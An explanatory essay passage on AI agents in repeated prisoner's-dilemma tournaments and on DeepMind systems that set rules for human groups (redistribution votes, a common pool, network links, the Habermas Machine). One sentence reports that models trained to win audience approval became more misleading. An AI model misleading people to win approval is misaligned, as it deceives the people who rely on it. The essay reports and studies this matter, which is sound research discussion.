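Gemini's change of behaviour matches the strategy recommended in game theory. Against a partner that never cooperates again after a defection, always cooperating earns an average of 30 points if the game has a 10% chance of ending after each round, while always defecting earns 14. If the chance is 75%, always cooperating earns 4 points and always defecting earns 5.3.

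The exact numbers of survivors mean less, because Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once and squared the scores, which exaggerated the differences between them. They also rounded to whole players, so a strategy with two copies had to score about 12% above average to gain a third. They describe the 25% tournament, in which no strategy gained or lost a copy, as an equilibrium "sweet spot", but the rounding may have hidden smaller differences. The OpenAI result is also weak evidence about the company's later models, some of which hardly cooperate at all in Affonso's tests.

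Conditional cooperators should do better than generous ones. Suppose, in a version of the two-shop example, that the shops have a 10% chance each week of never competing again. A conditional seller starts with a high price and then copies its rival's last price.

| Average total earned | Against a conditional seller | Against a constant undercutter |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional seller | 100 | 36 |
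| Constant undercutter | 54 | 40 |

If shops meet at random and conditional sellers make up more than 8% of the market, conditional sellers earn more than undercutters, and firms that copy successful competitors will copy them. Sellers that always price high earn less than undercutters at any market share, because they earn nothing when they meet an undercutter, while the undercutter earns 180.

Conditional cooperation doesn't help when relationships are short. If a relationship has a 75% chance of ending each week, undercutters earn more than conditional sellers, whatever share of the market each group holds. The same thing happened in the tournament, where tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, disappeared along with the OpenAI model. Besides Gemini, the only survivor was a suspicious version of tit-for-tat that opens by defecting. Amadae's rule therefore requires lasting relationships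 or a way for strangers to learn whom to trust.

In a tournament with long matches and models from three companies, the most forgiving model still gained copies. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku cooperated 63% of the time after a partner had just exploited it, compared with 47% for OpenAI's model and 9% for Gemini. Claude went from four copies to five and Gemini from four to six, while OpenAI's model fell to three.

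Trivedi and colleagues argue that optimising against others undermines itself, because the harder a system exploits a pattern in people's behaviour, the faster those people change it. This is a reason to doubt that ruthless agents would prosper for long. Gemini's victory in the short matches partly fits this argument. Gemini spread by exploiting cooperators until none were left, and the 24 remaining players then defected against each other for about 1 point a round, instead of the 3 that mutual cooperation would have given them.

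But those players still survived. An agent can ruin the conditions that made it successful and still keep its place if every rival that might have done better is already gone. The argument also applies to agents trained to cooperate. If rivals learn that a firm's agent always forgives, they will exploit it, and a test against opponents that don't adapt won't reveal this. A better test would put the agent among rivals that can retrain against it, then check some months later whether it still cooperates and whether its owner still wants it.

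## AI trained on the welfare of a human group

A cooperative agent can lose its place to a ruthless one because both compete in the same market. An AI can also set the terms for others without competing itself, for example by dividing money, suggesting who should deal with whom or drafting a text for others to vote on. Researchers at Google DeepMind have built four such systems. These systems optimise as hard as a pricing algorithm does, but they are scored on an outcome for a group of people.

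### Practising on simulated people

Reinforcement learning takes far more practice than volunteers can supply. One of the four programs trained for up to 50 million rounds of a game that people played for 15 rounds. The researchers therefore had their programs practise on software that imitates people.

1. People play a game for money, and the researchers record their choices.
2. The researchers build simulated players that make similar choices in similar situations.
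3. A program sets the terms for these simulated players, and training makes whatever raised the group's score more likely.
4. New people play under the finished program and under alternatives. Their choices can improve the simulated players for another round of training.

The reward *r* now measures the group's welfare rather than one firm's profit. It might be the total that all the players receive, or the number of them who would vote for the program's rule.

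### A redistribution rule put to the vote

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained a program to win votes. In each round, four players put coins into a fund, which grew by 60%, and a rule divided the proceeds. In the equal version, every player received 10 coins a round. In the other versions, one player received 10 and the other three received a smaller number, which was the same for each of them.

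If the rich player puts in 5 of 10 coins and the other three each put in all 4 of theirs, the 17 coins grow to 27.2. Three traditional rules divide this total as follows. The last column gives the AI's share of the vote against each rule, across all the inequality levels tested.

| Rule | Payout depends on | Rich player gets | Each other player gets | Vote for the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
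| Strict egalitarian | Nothing (equal shares) | 6.8 | 6.8 | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | Coins put in | 8.0 | 6.4 | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of own coins put in | 3.9 | 7.8 | 54.5% |

About 2,500 people played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under one of the others, then voted on which rule to use in a final paid game. Each rule's chance of being chosen equalled its share of the group's votes, so nobody could gain by voting against their real preference.

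The liberal egalitarian rule was the strongest alternative to the AI's, but it gives the rich player little reason to contribute. In the example, that player puts in 5 coins and gets 3.9 back. The AI's rule also rewarded people for what they gave relative to what they had, but it paid almost nothing to anyone who put in less than about half of their coins. Its advantage disappeared in the most unequal games, where the other players had 2 or 4 coins each and the rich player had 10. There it won 47.4% of the vote, statistically indistinguishable from a tie.

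Koster and colleagues trained 61 former players for about an hour to do the AI's job as referees, and paid them £2 for every vote they won. In a new group of 244 players, 63.3% preferred the AI's rule to the decisions of the human referees, who had responded less to what each player contributed.

El and Zou also trained models to win an audience's approval, and some became more misleading. Koster's program could not mislead voters in this way, because it could only hand out coins and the voters had already experienced the results for ten rounds. Training on approval seems safer when people judge a system by how it affected them rather than by what it told them.

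The researchers also trained a second program on simulated players that only maximised their own earnings. When endowments were unequal, it paid out mainly to the three poorer players, a majority. When real people played under this rule, the rich players soon stopped contributing, which left everyone with less, and 57.2% of participants preferred the rule trained on imitations of people. This partly supports Amadae's complaint about institutions that officials design for selfish people. But when everyone had 10 coins, the two rules did equally well.

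### Keeping a common pool full

Votes measure what people like, which may differ from what makes them better off. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) describes a program scored instead on the total pay of four players over a whole game. The program hands out units to the players from a pool of at most 200. Each player decides how many to return and keeps the rest as pay, and the returned units grow by 40%.

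If each player gets 50 and returns about 35.7, the pool refills to 200 and everyone keeps 14.3 a round indefinitely. If one player keeps all 50, the pool refills only to 150. Under equal shares, that player still gets 37.5 in the next round, so it gains by free-riding and others soon copy it. If shares instead depend on what each player last returned, the free-rider gets nothing, has nothing to return and can never rejoin, much like a shop punished by the grim trigger in the two-shop example.

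In the first experiment, 40 groups played under each of four rules.

| Rule | Pool lasted 40 rounds | Inequality of pay (Gini, 0 = equal) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 5% of games | about 0.1 |
| Half equal, half proportional | 30% | about 0.1 |
| Proportional to last return | 60%, never with all four players | just under 0.4 |
| AI | 65% | just over 0.2 |

Total pay under the AI was about 150% higher than under proportional shares, the best of the simple rules. The AI usually excluded free-riders for one to five rounds and then made them a generous offer. In the example, a free-rider gains 35.7 once and loses 14.3 for each round of exclusion. If the old terms then resume, one round of exclusion is too short to cancel the gain, but three rounds make free-riding a net loss.

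The AI was also stricter when the pool was low and shared more equally when it was full. Koster and colleagues turned this observation into a formula that anyone can follow:

offer = *w* × equal share + (1 − *w*) × share based on last return, where *w* = (pool/200)²².

The rule gives everyone the same amount when the pool is full. The weight of the equal part falls to 32% at 190 units and 10% at 180. In a second experiment, the rule produced as much total pay as the AI and distributed it more equally.

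The researchers then retrained the AI on the new data, and it earned the group somewhat more than the formula did, again with more inequality. Players clearly preferred the formula and judged it fairer and easier to understand. Part of that preference may come from the instructions, which explained how the formula worked but stated only the goal of the AI. Still, the AI's score did not depend on how earnings were distributed. It was the same whether four players kept 14.3 each or one player kept 57.1 and the others got nothing.

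### Advice on whom to deal with

A rule-setter may not need to control any money. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) placed 16 people in a network and had them choose each round whether to help all their neighbours. Helping cost 0.05 per neighbour and gave each neighbour 0.1. Between rounds, a program suggested links to make or break, and players could refuse.

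| Who suggested the links | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|
| Nobody (links stayed fixed) | 42.8% |
| Random choice | 57.0% |
| A rule that grouped cooperators together | 61.2% |
| AI | 77.7% |

Cooperation had started at about 69.5%, so only the AI raised it. Its training score combined the players' earnings with the quality of its recommendations. The AI linked cooperators to one another and broke links between defectors, which left most defectors with a few cooperative neighbours. It often suggested new links between cooperators and defectors early in the game, but did so less later.

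Cooperation rose under this arrangement, even though defectors never earned less on average than cooperators. A player interested only in money would have had no reason to start cooperating. McKee and colleagues suggest that fairness and conformity probably contributed to the rise.

As in the pool game, a simple copy of the AI raised cooperation by about as much as the AI did. The researchers wrote a short table of probabilities based on the AI's behaviour, such as a 4.8% chance of breaking a link between a cooperator and a defector in round 1 and a 72.2% chance in the last round.

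The AI's lead over older methods is less certain. McKee and colleagues based their clustering rule on *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020), in which programmed bots raised cooperation from 60.4% to 79.4%. In McKee and colleagues' own experiment, cooperation fell under the rule. Differences in the set-up may explain this, but they would also make it hard to generalise the size of the AI's advantage.

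### Drafting a statement for a divided group

The Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, turns the opinions of a small group into a group statement. Each member writes a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts possible statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system then holds a simulated election and shows the group the winning statement. Members write criticisms, and the system repeats the process with those included.

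The predicted rankings serve the same purpose as the simulated players in the other studies. The developers removed parts of the system to test their effects and found that the simulated election contributed most to the members' approval.

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), the developers tested the system on 5,734 people. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. Groups also disagreed less after mediated discussions, but not after unmediated ones. The time saved may matter more than the modest preference for the system's statements, since the system took seconds and the human mediators took several minutes.

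Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), some of whom built the AI mediator they describe, report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that its first drafts gave majority and minority views weight in proportion to their numbers, although a system that looks for agreement might be expected to ignore minorities. The drafts it revised after criticism gave minorities more than proportional weight.

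### Who decides what counts as welfare?

Koster and colleagues present the vote in their 2022 experiment as a way to spare AI researchers from choosing the objective. The vote does this only partly, because someone still has to decide to use majority voting. They acknowledge that a majority could use such a system against a minority, and suggest adding protections to the objective, much as laws protect minorities.

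The method used to combine people's opinions can change the result even when the opinions stay the same. Suppose three members of a group rate statement A at 9 out of 10 and statement B at 7, while the other two rate A at 1 and B at 6. A majority ranks A first, so A wins a ranked election. But B has the higher total, 33 to 29, and is better for the least satisfied member.

Adding up ratings would therefore favour the compromise, but it would also give people a reason to exaggerate. If the three members who prefer A claimed to rate B at 1, A would win by 29 to 15. Tessler and colleagues give this risk as a reason for using rankings, which record only the order of people's preferences.

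Other critics object to consensus as a goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's argument that Habermas himself never wanted discussion steered towards consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply, in effect, that common ground can include a clear account of a group's disagreements, and that the statements are proposals for people to amend or reject.

A rule-setter that serves a group may also harm people outside it, such as the two shops' customers. None of the experiments included such outsiders, so they can't show how a rule-setter would treat them.

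### Could people cheat the system?

The stakes were small. Players in the redistribution game earned at most £8, and those in the network game earned $11.79 on average. Someone with so little to gain may not bother to look for loopholes, but a fishing firm whose quota was set by an AI would probably hire people to look for them.

Short games could hide the same problem, because players need time to learn how to exploit the AI. Koster and colleagues tested this in the pool game by having 80 groups play three games in a row, under either the retrained AI or proportional shares. Total pay rose from the first game to the third under the AI and fell under proportional shares, so experience alone didn't teach people to exploit the AI. But these players again knew only the AI's goal and had less than two hours' practice, so a determined cheat with a copy of the program might do better.

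The Habermas Machine is open to a different kind of cheating, because it treats the opinions people give as sincere. A member could exaggerate their view to pull the group's statement towards it. Tessler and colleagues say researchers still need to study how often people would do this, and whether participants would act in good faith when a real political decision depended on the result.

### From experiments to institutions

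No government, company or other institution is known to have adopted any of the four systems, although a small local trial could easily have gone unnoticed. In a 2026 review, Tessler and colleagues describe possible uses in school boards, neighbourhood associations and university governance, but still ask who should train and run such a system. Koster and colleagues call Democratic AI a research method, not a recipe for putting AI in charge of public policy.

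Once an AI has found a good policy, an institution might no longer need the AI. In both the pool game and the network game, researchers could write down a simple rule that did about as well as the AI. A council could debate such a rule, publish it and later repeal it without depending on the company that trained the AI, which would also make lock-in less likely.

Newer projects try to reach larger groups. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) studies allocation in a network where every participant is also a local pool, so no single allocator divides one central stock. The Habermas Machine's experiments used groups of up to five. For 1,000 people, Tessler and colleagues propose starting with 100 groups of ten and merging their statements in stages, because very large groups might otherwise approve only bland statements.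 They say the method still needs testing.

*Habermolt* (2026) gives each participant in an AI-mediated discussion an AI representative to deliberate in their place, because people have limited time to read, write and come back. This would let more people take part, but it would also make AI agents strategic players again, each acting for one person. As in Anthropic's office market, people with weaker representatives might get less of what they want without noticing.
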